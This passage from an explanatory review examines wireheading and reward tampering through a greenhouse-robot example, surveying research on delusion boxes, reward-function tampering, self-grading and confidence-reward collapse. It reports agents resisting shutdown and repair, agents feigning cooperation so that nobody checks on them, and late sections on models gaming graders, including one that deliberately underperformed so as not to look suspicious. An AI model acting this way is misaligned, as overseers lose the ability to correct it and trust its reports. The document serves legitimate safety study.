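The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box could produce the right observations in three steps and the real task took ten, the agent would use the box once it put the chance of this working above 1 in 128. However, Ring and Orseau define this agent's goal entirely in terms of observations, so the result doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is that the plants really are watered.

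The reinforcement-learning agent changes only the reward and leaves the rest of each observation intact, so it stays informed about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening in the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes those two agents more like human drug users.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. But it avoids the delusion box only because its goal is to learn, and people usually want a machine to do more than learn. A knowledge-seeking greenhouse robot, for example, might stop watering a bed to find out what happens. The argument about the box also covers only an ideal agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn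 about its environment to behave similarly, and they present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems.

### Why the reward-driven agent tries to survive

An agent loses nothing by using a delusion box as long as nothing can harm it. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's own program inside the environment, where other things could read and rewrite it. They also defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

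They then considered a simple case in which the agent's program can be only its original self or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The original program sets the box to give a reward of 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original is intact. The survival agent's utility follows the same rule. Because both agents also look equally far ahead, an ideal reward-driven agent and an ideal survival agent make the same choices.

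The match depends on the setup. Replacement is the only danger and always reduces the reward to zero, and the agent still receives full information about the outside world, so it can collect its reward and watch for threats at the same time. Ring and Orseau think the result also holds "under reasonable circumstances", but they prove it only for this case.

The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice because it cannot use the box and keep watch at once. It might first look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could find safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has the same problem, but worse, because every look at the real world brings surprises that lower its utility. A knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay intact, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

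A survival agent may also become very timid. If it comes to believe that an action will get its program deleted even for one step, it may never try that action again, and so never find out that it was wrong.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

The delusion box doesn't show which part of a real machine an agent would interfere with. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw causal diagrams to find out. Arrows in the diagrams show which things influence which others, from the agent's actions to its rewards. For the greenhouse robot, the paths would include:

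- action → soil → probe reading → score
- action → moisture target → score
- action → water around the probe → probe reading → score

The designer wants the robot to use the path through the soil. An agent has a reason to cause something, as a means to reward, only if its actions can cause it and it raises the reward. If no path runs from an action through the moisture target to the score, the robot has no such reason to change the target. Finding a path does not prove that the robot has such a reason, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible, and that influence may be too weak to matter.

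Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with its input. Overwriting the score counts as tampering with the reward function, because they treat the program's output as part of that function.

One example of an agent tampering with its reward function is set in a small grid world, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly starts with rocks worth 1 and diamonds worth −1. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the rewards. The agent can also change them itself by standing on certain squares. The best plan for a standard reinforcement-learning agent is to make both rocks and diamonds worth 1 and then collect everything.

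Everitt and colleagues say an agent is tampering whenever it breaks the conditions under which its reward function would come to match what the user wanted. This includes walking around the user to avoid being corrected. In the greenhouse, a robot that hid whenever a technician came to recalibrate it would be tampering even if it never changed a line of code.

The standard agent tampers because of what it adds up. In their notation it maximises the sum of

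R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over all future steps t, where Sₜ is the state of the world at that step and Θₜ stands for the reward function in force at that step. The agent's actions can change Θₜ, and the changed function then scores the result. This is the circularity of the satisfaction-seeking robot in mathematical form. An agent has no reason to change the function only in odd cases, such as when every state already earns the maximum.

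Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering by letting the agent add fake diamonds to its own view. They compare these to little pictures taped to a camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. A self-driving car could similarly exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived.

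An agent that fakes the inputs to its satisfaction program loses information it needs for planning if it relies on the same sensor. A gardening robot that puts its only moisture probe in a cup of water can no longer tell which beds are dry. If it also has a camera that the program ignores, it can fool the program and still see the beds. Separate sensors therefore strengthen the incentive to fake inputs.

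The distinction matters for prevention because engineers can run a reward program on any input and check the output, but they can't so easily check how a probe would respond to every state of the greenhouse. Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to design agents with no reason to tamper, instead of locking the reward system away, which they expect a capable enough agent to get around.

### Six places to tamper

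Majha and colleagues divide the machine more finely. They call an agent "partially embedded" if its actions can affect its own rewards, observations or beliefs as well as the state of the world outside, and they find six places where it might interfere:

| Target | What the greenhouse robot might do |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | write 1 over its satisfaction score |
| Reward function | change the program so that any soil counts as on target |
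| Observation signal | replace the readings from the probe with "moist" |
| Observation function | recalibrate the probe so that all soil reads as moist |
| Belief | write "the soil is moist" into its memory |
| Belief update | change its reasoning so that any reading counts as evidence of moist soil |

Which of these methods works depends on what the reward is calculated from. If a program could calculate reward directly from the true state of the soil, the robot would gain nothing by faking its observations. Real programs have only observations to work from, so faking them raises the reward. If the reward depends on the robot's beliefs instead, a reading the robot knows to be false no longer helps, but editing the belief does. Majha and colleagues aren't sure that Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, prevents such editing, because even a perfectly calculated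 belief has to be stored in memory, where the robot might be able to change it. The NARS operation that lets the system doubt a belief would be a mild version of this editing.

They demonstrated the first four kinds in a simulated grid world, using an approximation of AIXI that plans ahead. The agent could look for a square that dispensed reward, or step on a blue square that altered its own workings. In one version, the blue square replaced every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. In another, it made every square look as if it held gold. Some agents had too little computing power to discover the benefit of the blue square, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on it.

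The agents knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position. The demonstrations therefore show that a planner will take a shortcut it can foresee, but they give little evidence of how often a learning agent would discover one. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of wireheading also covers some useful behaviour. A robot that improved its observation function by cleaning its probe would count as wireheading, even though the plants would benefit.

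### A proof that manipulation wins

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove that under certain conditions an agent always does better by manipulating its reward than by working. They call this a dominance lemma and test its prediction on language models that grade their own answers.

The lemma separates "task actions", which affect the agent's observations only by changing the world, from a manipulation that affects the observations directly. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the manipulation is available in every state. It also assumes that the manipulation always brings an expected reward of 1, while no task action ever brings more than r, where r is less than 1.

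An agent that manipulates at every step collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No agent can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. Now suppose the agent takes one task action and then does as well as possible from the next step on. It collects at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

Subtracting this from the first total leaves 1 − r, which is positive, so manipulating now is better than working now in every state and for any discount factor. With r at 0.85 and γ at 0.9, manipulation gives a total of 10, and one step of honest work lowers that to at most 9.85.

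The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because no action can do better than one that gives the maximum everywhere and forever. Wetting the probe doesn't meet the assumptions, since it gives only 0.9. Overwriting the score meets them only if the robot can do it at any time, even with a flat battery, and nobody ever stops it from doing so.

A small risk of getting caught can reverse the result. Suppose honest work brings 0.85 at every step, which totals 8.5 when γ is 0.9. If the owners scrap a robot they catch cheating, and the chance of catching it is above about 2% per step, cheating is worth less than 8.5 and the robot does better by watering the plants. The lemma also describes the best possible policy, which an agent in training may never find.

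### Whether a satisfied robot would sit idle

A robot that has set its score to 1 might seem to have nothing left to do. It would let the plants die but might otherwise be no more dangerous than a broken appliance.

For a simple learner this is probably right. In the learning rule behind Turner's argument, reward changes behaviour only when it differs from the baseline. If every reward is 1, the baseline soon reaches 1, learning stops, and the robot keeps doing whatever it was doing. It could still do damage, such as by leaving a tap running, but it wouldn't defend itself. It might not even keep itself running, like the man in Niven's novella who starved with the current on.

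A planner is different because it compares futures. The robot would lose its score if the battery ran flat, so it has a reason to recharge. It would also lose its score of 1 if a technician repaired the program or switched the robot off. The score stays at 1 while the robot locks the door, so it loses no satisfaction by keeping the technician out. With γ at 0.99, a score of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. Repairing the program and putting the robot back to work at 0.85 would reduce that total by 15, while scrapping the robot would reduce it by 100, so the robot has much more reason to resist being scrapped than being repaired.

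The dominance lemma describes an agent that could sit idle, because manipulation is always available to it and always gives it the maximum reward, so nothing threatens that reward. Ring and Orseau's agent, however, can lose its program, and it behaves like a survival agent. Whether a wireheading agent would be idle or defensive therefore depends largely on whether anything can take its reward away, which is usually possible in the real world.

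Bostrom rejects a similar argument for harmlessness, although he doesn't discuss wireheading by name. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no rivals would want only enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a virtual reality. With extra resources, the system could run faster and for longer, make backup copies and build defences. As technology improved, these resources would become easier to get, so even a slight gain in security could justify acquiring them.

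A limited goal doesn't necessarily limit an agent's effort. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to count them repeatedly, because each check makes it slightly more certain of success. A satisfied robot could keep checking its memory for errors in the same way. The benefit of each check shrinks quickly, but the agent will continue as long as checking has no downside for it and no other action would raise its satisfaction more.

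Bostrom qualifies this claim, noting that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, and that an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may have few resources left to take. He also allows that a system that gives very little weight to the future may not prepare for it. For example, a robot that maximised only its score at the next step would have almost no reason to build defences.

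### From a guarded signal to a catastrophe

In a 2022 paper in *AI Magazine*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that reward-seeking agents can learn to interfere with how their reward is delivered. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the display or the number the camera sees. To find out, it can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, so it should control that.

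The agent then has a reason to stop anyone from removing the card. Cohen and Hutter argue that it could always use more energy to make its control a little more secure, while people need energy for things such as growing food. In a popular account in The Decoder, they write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

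The argument has six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the display.
- A test that separates the two hypotheses costs it little.
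- An agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, which would include taking lasting control of its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four support the claim that the agent would interfere with its reward, and the last two are needed to conclude that this interference would lead to a catastrophe.

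Turner's distinction between knowing about reward and wanting it applies to the first step, since a monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it. But the argument doesn't depend on the agent valuing reward for its own sake. An agent that maximizes reward for another reason, such as avoiding retraining, may behave the same way for as long as that reason lasts.

The fourth assumption is weaker for an agent under close supervision. If people would switch the robot off for holding a card in front of its camera, a rational agent might put off the test. The delay depends on people continuing to watch and on the agent expecting them to.

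The last two assumptions are the most open to doubt. The lack of a proof that something is impossible is weak evidence that a particular machine can do it. A simple greenhouse robot, for example, could not overpower humanity. But the argument is about agents far more capable than people. It is more plausible for them because defending a signal against every possible threat is an open-ended task, and people are among the threats.

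An agent that can tamper with its own beliefs still has a reason to deal with the technician and the off switch first, if it cares about its future reward. It could make itself believe that its signal was safe and stop worrying, but it would have to plan that edit using its current beliefs, according to which both are still threats.

An agent can defend its signal without attacking anyone. For a weak robot, open resistance is the surest way to get scrapped, and letting the plants die would bring a technician. It might do best to overwrite its score and keep watering the plants so that nobody comes to check. It would then stay useful to its owners for as long as it needed their goodwill. Bostrom gives the same warning about any agent that cooperates only as a means to something else.

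## Experiments with agents that can set their own satisfaction

It takes good planning for a robot to overwrite its score but keep watering so that nobody comes to check. An agent that learns by trial and error may use the ability to set its own satisfaction much less cleverly. Metoyer tested this by giving the maze agent with three needs an action that satisfied all of them at once.

### A maze with a reset action

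In DoorKey, the maze with the key, the door and the goal, an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The agent gets a reward of nearly 1 if it reaches the goal quickly and 0.1 if it takes all 640 steps. Its three needs are for new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is zero when fully satisfied and grows a little at every step. The agent gets a reward whenever the squared drive falls.

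The agent has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In half of the main DoorKey runs, Metoyer made that idle action reset every need to zero. This is like giving the greenhouse robot a button that marks the soil as moist and the battery as full. The button changes the inputs to the reward formula but leaves the formula itself unchanged.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. PPO calculates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and it can rescale these differences within each batch of experience. Metoyer trained agents with and without this rescaling, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

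| Maze | Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the reset cut the total from 71 of 80 runs to 2. In KeyCorridor, the maze with the ball, no run with the reset succeeded.

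With rescaling on, the task reward alone was enough in 11 of 20 DoorKey runs. So the satisfaction signal could help a lot when the agent could not reset it, but was worse than no signal when the agent could.

### Why this is a failure of learning

The agents stopped working even though pressing the button did not earn them more reward. Homeostatic reward is capped, so an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it resets its needs. An agent that resets its needs and then walks to the goal earns most of that 0.75 and the task reward as well.

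Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of DoorKey, where the shortest solution typically took 17 steps. The best routes used the reset once or twice, at the start and sometimes again just before the goal. With γ at 0.99, they earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents averaged between 0.69 and 0.72 on the same layouts, less than half as much. In a smaller maze, Metoyer calculated the optimal policy exactly. It pressed the button once or twice, reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps, and gained less than 0.05 from having the button.

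Unlike the agents in the dominance lemma, which lose reward by working, these agents lost reward by not working, so they failed by their own standard as well as the designer's.

In the four DoorKey settings with the reset, the trained agents still acted largely at random, so saying that they "learned to tamper" overstates the result. A policy's entropy measures how random its choices are, and is about 1.95 when seven actions are equally likely. At the end of training, the typical entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in the matching settings without it. The agents with the reset did learn something about when to press the button. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14% of steps, whereas they pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when their needs grew four times as fast. Otherwise they mostly wandered,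 picking up the key in at least 73% of episodes but opening the door in no more than 17%.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that wanders at random presses the button about every seven steps, which is often enough to keep its needs close to zero. It already earns nearly all the satisfaction available, and the only large reward left is for reaching the goal, which it rarely does. Each press also brings a little immediate relief, and these frequent small rewards may obscure the rare large one.

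The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents with the reset reached the goal at some point, usually early. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had started to learn the way there. The other 70 had apparently reached it by luck.

PPO's settings may also matter. The algorithm usually includes a small bonus for acting randomly, and Metoyer used only one size of bonus. A smaller bonus might let the goal reward dominate.

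### What a price on the reset changed

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, using DoorKey with slowly growing needs and rescaling on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Runs averaging at least one press per episode | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 | 35 steps |
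| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0 | 22 steps |

The reward formula may explain why a penalty of 0.01 per press was too small. If nothing else relieves the agent's needs, each is at k/160 after k steps without a press, so pressing again earns 3(k/160)². This exceeds 0.01 after 10 steps. With that penalty, the agents pressed about once every 23 steps, when a press earned roughly 0.06. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent has to wait 30 steps before another press is worth it, and in that time it could have walked to the goal.

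Metoyer tested no penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which learning recovers could be anywhere in that range. Even with a penalty of 0.1, the agents succeeded in an average of 60% of episodes over all of training, compared with 90% for agents that had no reset. A penalty also requires recognising the tampering. In the maze, a program can count the presses because each is a labelled action, but the designer of a greenhouse robot would have to think of the cup of water before penalising its use.

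### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and reported how all of them turned out. The evidence did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses, and some of these failed predictions changed the interpretation.

With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 agents solved the maze and 7 kept pressing, whereas Metoyer had expected only 3 to solve it and 17 to keep pressing. Of the agents that found the goal and then lost it, 9% had partly learned the route first. Metoyer had expected at least a fifth, so Metoyer now describes the agents as never having learned the task rather than as having been lured away from it.

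Other failed predictions concerned what Metoyer calls farming, in which an agent without a reset keeps dropping the key and grabbing it again. In DoorKey, farming became more common as needs grew faster. No agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Metoyer had a formula for how tempting farming should be, based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward. According to the formula, changing the discount factor should have nearly eliminated farming, but 7 of 10 agents farmed both before and after the change. Metoyer also predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm in KeyCorridor when needs grew fastest. Some did early in training, but none did by the end.

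Farming did not benefit the agents either. At the fastest growth rate in DoorKey, farmers lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode because their other two needs went almost entirely unmet. Turning off the rescaling stopped the farming in DoorKey, a result Metoyer had not predicted, but it did not help agents that had the reset.

### Language models that grade their own answers

Metoyer's agents could not earn full reward from the button alone, but Africa and Ting tested language models that could earn full reward whatever their output. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. A program scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary.

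They used three versions of the training:

- **Control:** the reward is the answer's true score.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward is still the true score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade is its reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade versions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from letting the grade set the reward.

After 500 rounds of Selfgrade training on summaries, Llama gave itself a grade of about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. Under Control, its true score reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. Under Selfgrade, grade inflation was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

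A model can learn to give itself higher grades without planning to. If it happens to grade one answer 0.6 and another 0.9, the learning rule makes the higher grade more likely next time, regardless of the answer's quality.

When the grade did not affect the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews but still about 0.55 on summaries. Letting the grade set the reward therefore added about 0.37 on summaries. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence. Honest training would not correct this, because it rewards good answers and never penalises a wrong grade. The scoring may also account for some of the inflation, since a sensible summary can share few words with the reference.

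Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right under Selfgrade training while inflating its grades. A simple explanation is that it could already add single digits and nothing in the training made it stop. Africa and Ting suggest a more complicated one, that capable models may treat honest work and inflation as two sources of reward that add up, but a right answer earned nothing extra in this version.

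### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

In self-grading, a model rates its own answer. Researchers can instead measure how confident the model was as it wrote. This appeals to developers because checking answers is expensive, and for some problems nobody has the answers.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is "self-certainty". This measures how far the probabilities are from being all equal. For one token it is

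C = −(1/V) × [log(Vp₁) + log(Vp₂) + … + log(Vp_V)]

where V is the size of the vocabulary and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities. The reward is the average of C over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, equal probabilities give a C of 0. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, C is 0.43, and if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 2.08. Whether the likely token is the right one has no effect on the result.

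Intuitor is based on the idea that models tend to be less confident about problems they cannot solve. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average self-certainty more likely. Training on 7,500 maths problems raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard maths test, compared with 63.6% when the model was rewarded for correct answers instead. On a programming test, which neither version had trained for, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewarding correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

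Some of this improvement comes from learning to answer in the expected form. A model half that size went from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school maths, but it had at first written mostly repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the early gains in their own experiments to better instruction-following. Models that already followed instructions well gained little.

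Zhao and colleagues also tried having a frozen copy of the original model do the scoring. After about 100 updates, the model in training was adding a second, already solved problem after its answer, which raised its average certainty. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training scored itself. Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation, but later experiments suggest that the protection doesn't last.

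### How confidence training collapses

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on three confidence rewards, including self-certainty. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes to below its starting level. One model that specialised in maths kept improving.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, recorded a sharper fall when they ran Intuitor on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. In one answer from late in an Intuitor run, the model had to find the divisors of a number and worked out that 284/2 = 142. It then listed and checked the divisors repeatedly, leaving out 142 each time. Its self-certainty on this problem was still higher than at the checkpoint where it had performed best.

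Something similar happens in programming. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests. With one confidence reward, the model scored 16.6% at step 30, higher than the 15.4% that the model trained on tests had reached by step 100. But between steps 10 and 100, all four confidence rewards shortened the model's answers from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and most of the reasoning disappeared. With self-certainty as the reward, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

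How a model collapses depends partly on the reward formula. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that need no correct answers. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty held up better, as did majority voting, which rewards the model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings they had found, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The formula can't fully explain the form of the collapse, though, because Jin and colleagues saw answers shrink even under rewards that average over length.

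### Why it helps before it hurts

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse by "sharpening", meaning that training makes the model's existing preferences stronger. Majority voting is the simplest case. If a share p of the model's attempts give the most common answer, then fully optimising for the reward would change that share to

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Here k is a number above 1, which is larger when training allows the model to change more. If k = 3 and 40% of attempts agree on an answer, that share rises to 67% after one step, 86% after two and 95% after three. A real training step achieves only part of this increase, but He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% as long as the same answer remains the most common and each step increases its share.

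If a model's most common answer to a problem is right, training takes it from being right, say, 40% of the time to nearly every time, but if that answer is wrong, the model stops giving the correct answers it sometimes gave before. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a model on each of 25 problems separately, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

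This explains why some problems get better and others worse, but not why accuracy on the same problem can rise and then fall. Lu and colleagues constructed an example in which that provably happens. A model begins its answer with one of three tokens:

| First token | Probability at the start | Certainty of the text that follows | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | low | no |
| C | 19% | medium | yes |
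| W | 1% | high | no |

At first, rewarding certainty moves probability from B to C, because C leads to more certain text. This raises the chance of a correct answer from 19% to about 52%. But W leads to even more certain text, so training eventually moves nearly all the probability there, and the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero while self-certainty keeps rising. Lu and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example proves only that it can happen. In a real model, W could be endless repetition, which the model rarely writes at first but finds very easy to predict.

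Stopping training early is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to know when to stop without correct answers. Training on very little data also works. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Training on 32 problems improved the model's results on other maths competitions even when the model's most common answer was wrong for nearly all 32. He and colleagues think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, without altering how it reasons in general.

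Lu and colleagues tried to make the reward itself harder to earn. Their method ranks the tokens in each answer by certainty and compares answers at ten points along the ranking. An answer beats another only if it is more certain at eight of the ten, and earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Very short answers do not count. Under this method, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75% in the middle of training to 71% at the end, while under Intuitor it fell from 69% to 25%. That is a large improvement, but the run lasted only 115 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable set-up had taken about 1,000 steps to fail.

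A model can also judge itself on something it can check. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then asked the same models whether each attempt was correct. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the models started to exploit them, but accuracy recovered and the models kept improving at the task. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, which makes this self-assessment harder to exploit than a feeling of confidence.

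### How confidence compares with satisfaction

Like a satisfaction variable, confidence comes from the system's own workings and can rise while nothing outside gets better. Its link to the outside is even weaker, since the greenhouse robot's score at least starts from a probe in the soil. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that no correct answer, event in the environment or human judgement anchors confidence-based rewards.

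Confidence also has no set point. The greenhouse robot can be fully satisfied, and watering more after that lowers its score. Self-certainty, however, has no maximum and no level that counts as too much. Psi theory's need for certainty is closer to satisfaction in this respect, because the agent meets it by making predictions that come true.

The training program calculates these models' self-certainty and uses it to adjust them. The models do not read it or try to raise it themselves, so it works as a reward and not as a goal. The results still resemble what Ring and Orseau expected of their prediction-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box to show itself something easy to predict. A language model's input includes the text it has already written, so by repeating itself it makes its input predictable without a delusion box.

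Researchers call both confidence rewards and curiosity rewards "intrinsic", which can cause confusion because the two have opposing effects. Curiosity rewards favor what is unfamiliar. The survey describes one method that combines majority voting with a novelty reward to counteract the collapse.

### Reward tampering in larger models

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the agent a way to raise its reward or made its own confidence the reward. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model might tamper with its reward without being trained to. Their work was an early demonstration that small exploits can lead to larger ones. According to Metoyer's summary, models trained in environments they could game sometimes generalised to tampering with their own reward.

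The strongest later evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who found that a late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. On tasks designed to reveal this kind of behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of the transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one case, a model found a hidden grading file and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it.

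Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It deliberately handed in a worse solution than it could have, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These models gamed an outside grader rather than a satisfaction variable. But they were far more capable than the models in the self-grading and confidence experiments, and they found ways to game the grader that nobody had labelled for them.

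### What small experiments can support

Metoyer's mazes show that capping a satisfaction signal does not guarantee that an agent will learn its task. They involve only one learning algorithm and a small network, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The results cannot be used to estimate how often a household robot would fail in this way.

Using larger models should affect the two experiments differently. A better learner should do well in Metoyer's mazes, because the policy that earns the most reward, pressing the button once or twice and then walking to the goal, also solves the maze. In the Selfgrade version of Africa and Ting's experiment, a better learner would discover sooner that giving itself the top grade always earns reward, and its answers would have no more effect on its reward than before.

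The outcome of confidence training should depend on how often a model's preferred answers are right. In a comparison of seven models by He and colleagues, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. This suggests that a stronger model could train on its own confidence for longer, but it would still become more confident in its wrong answers.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether an agent would defend its signal. In Metoyer's mazes, nobody tried to take the reset away, and the models that graded themselves could not stop the researchers from changing the reward.

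## Making goals refer to the world

The agents in those experiments learned from numbers that they could raise without doing better at their tasks. Designers could guard such a number more closely, or they could build an agent that doesn't plan to raise it. A greenhouse robot of this kind uses its world model to predict how each plan would affect the soil, and scores the predicted condition of the soil. It still reads its moisture probe, but only to find out how the plants are doing.

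### Judging changes by present goals

The Friendly AI proposal that Goertzel criticised in 2002 already contained a version of this idea. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) responded to the claim that whatever part of a mind registers success must become its real goal. One of his replies was that this confusion would have no natural end, since a mind that mistook a counter of achieved goals for the goals themselves might go on to mistake its beliefs about the counter for the counter. This doesn't rule out the first mistake, because a planner programmed to score plans by the counter will pursue the counter without making the second mistake.

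His better reply is that an agent considering a change to itself imagines the future the change would bring and checks how far that future fulfils its current goals, rather than the goals it would have by then. Yudkowsky describes such an agent foreseeing a breakdown that gives it huge amounts of pleasure, and reacting with "Uh oh" instead of "Oh boy!"

Under this rule, the greenhouse robot's shortcuts stop paying:

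| Plan | Satisfaction the robot would read afterwards | Predicted world, scored by present goals |
|---|---|---|
| Water the beds thoroughly | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wet only the probe | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reset the moisture target | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Overwrite the satisfaction score | 1 | 0.6 |

In each of the last three plans, the world model predicts soil at 0.4 and the battery at 0.8, which are their current values.

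The last column depends on two requirements that Tyler sets out in *The Wirehead Problem*. The agent has to judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals have to represent the state that the designer wants. Resetting the target fails because of the first requirement, and wetting the probe fails because of the second. An agent can meet the first without the second. Tyler's example is a machine that has to cool the planet by minimising the readings of a set of thermometers. It might leave its goal unchanged and dip the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Tyler expects the second requirement to cause most of the trouble.

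Yudkowsky preferred this approach to locking the goal system away. His example of locking is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any promising conjecture. The rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards, so Lenat added a small part that they could not change. LeCun's fixed cost module offers similar protection. Yudkowsky thought such protection would work while an AI was young but not in the long term. In his view, an AI should not change its goal system until it can predict the effects, and once it can, it can reject harmful changes itself.

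### Goals that the agent could be wrong about

An agent that judges everything by its present goals has a reason to protect those goals, even from its own programmers, as Bostrom describes. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with three goals that predicts that, if its programmers removed one, it would fulfil only the other two.

He tried to solve this by changing what the agent takes its goal to be. The greenhouse robot could have any of these goals:

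- to achieve whatever its memory lists under "healthy plants"
- to achieve green leaves and moist soil
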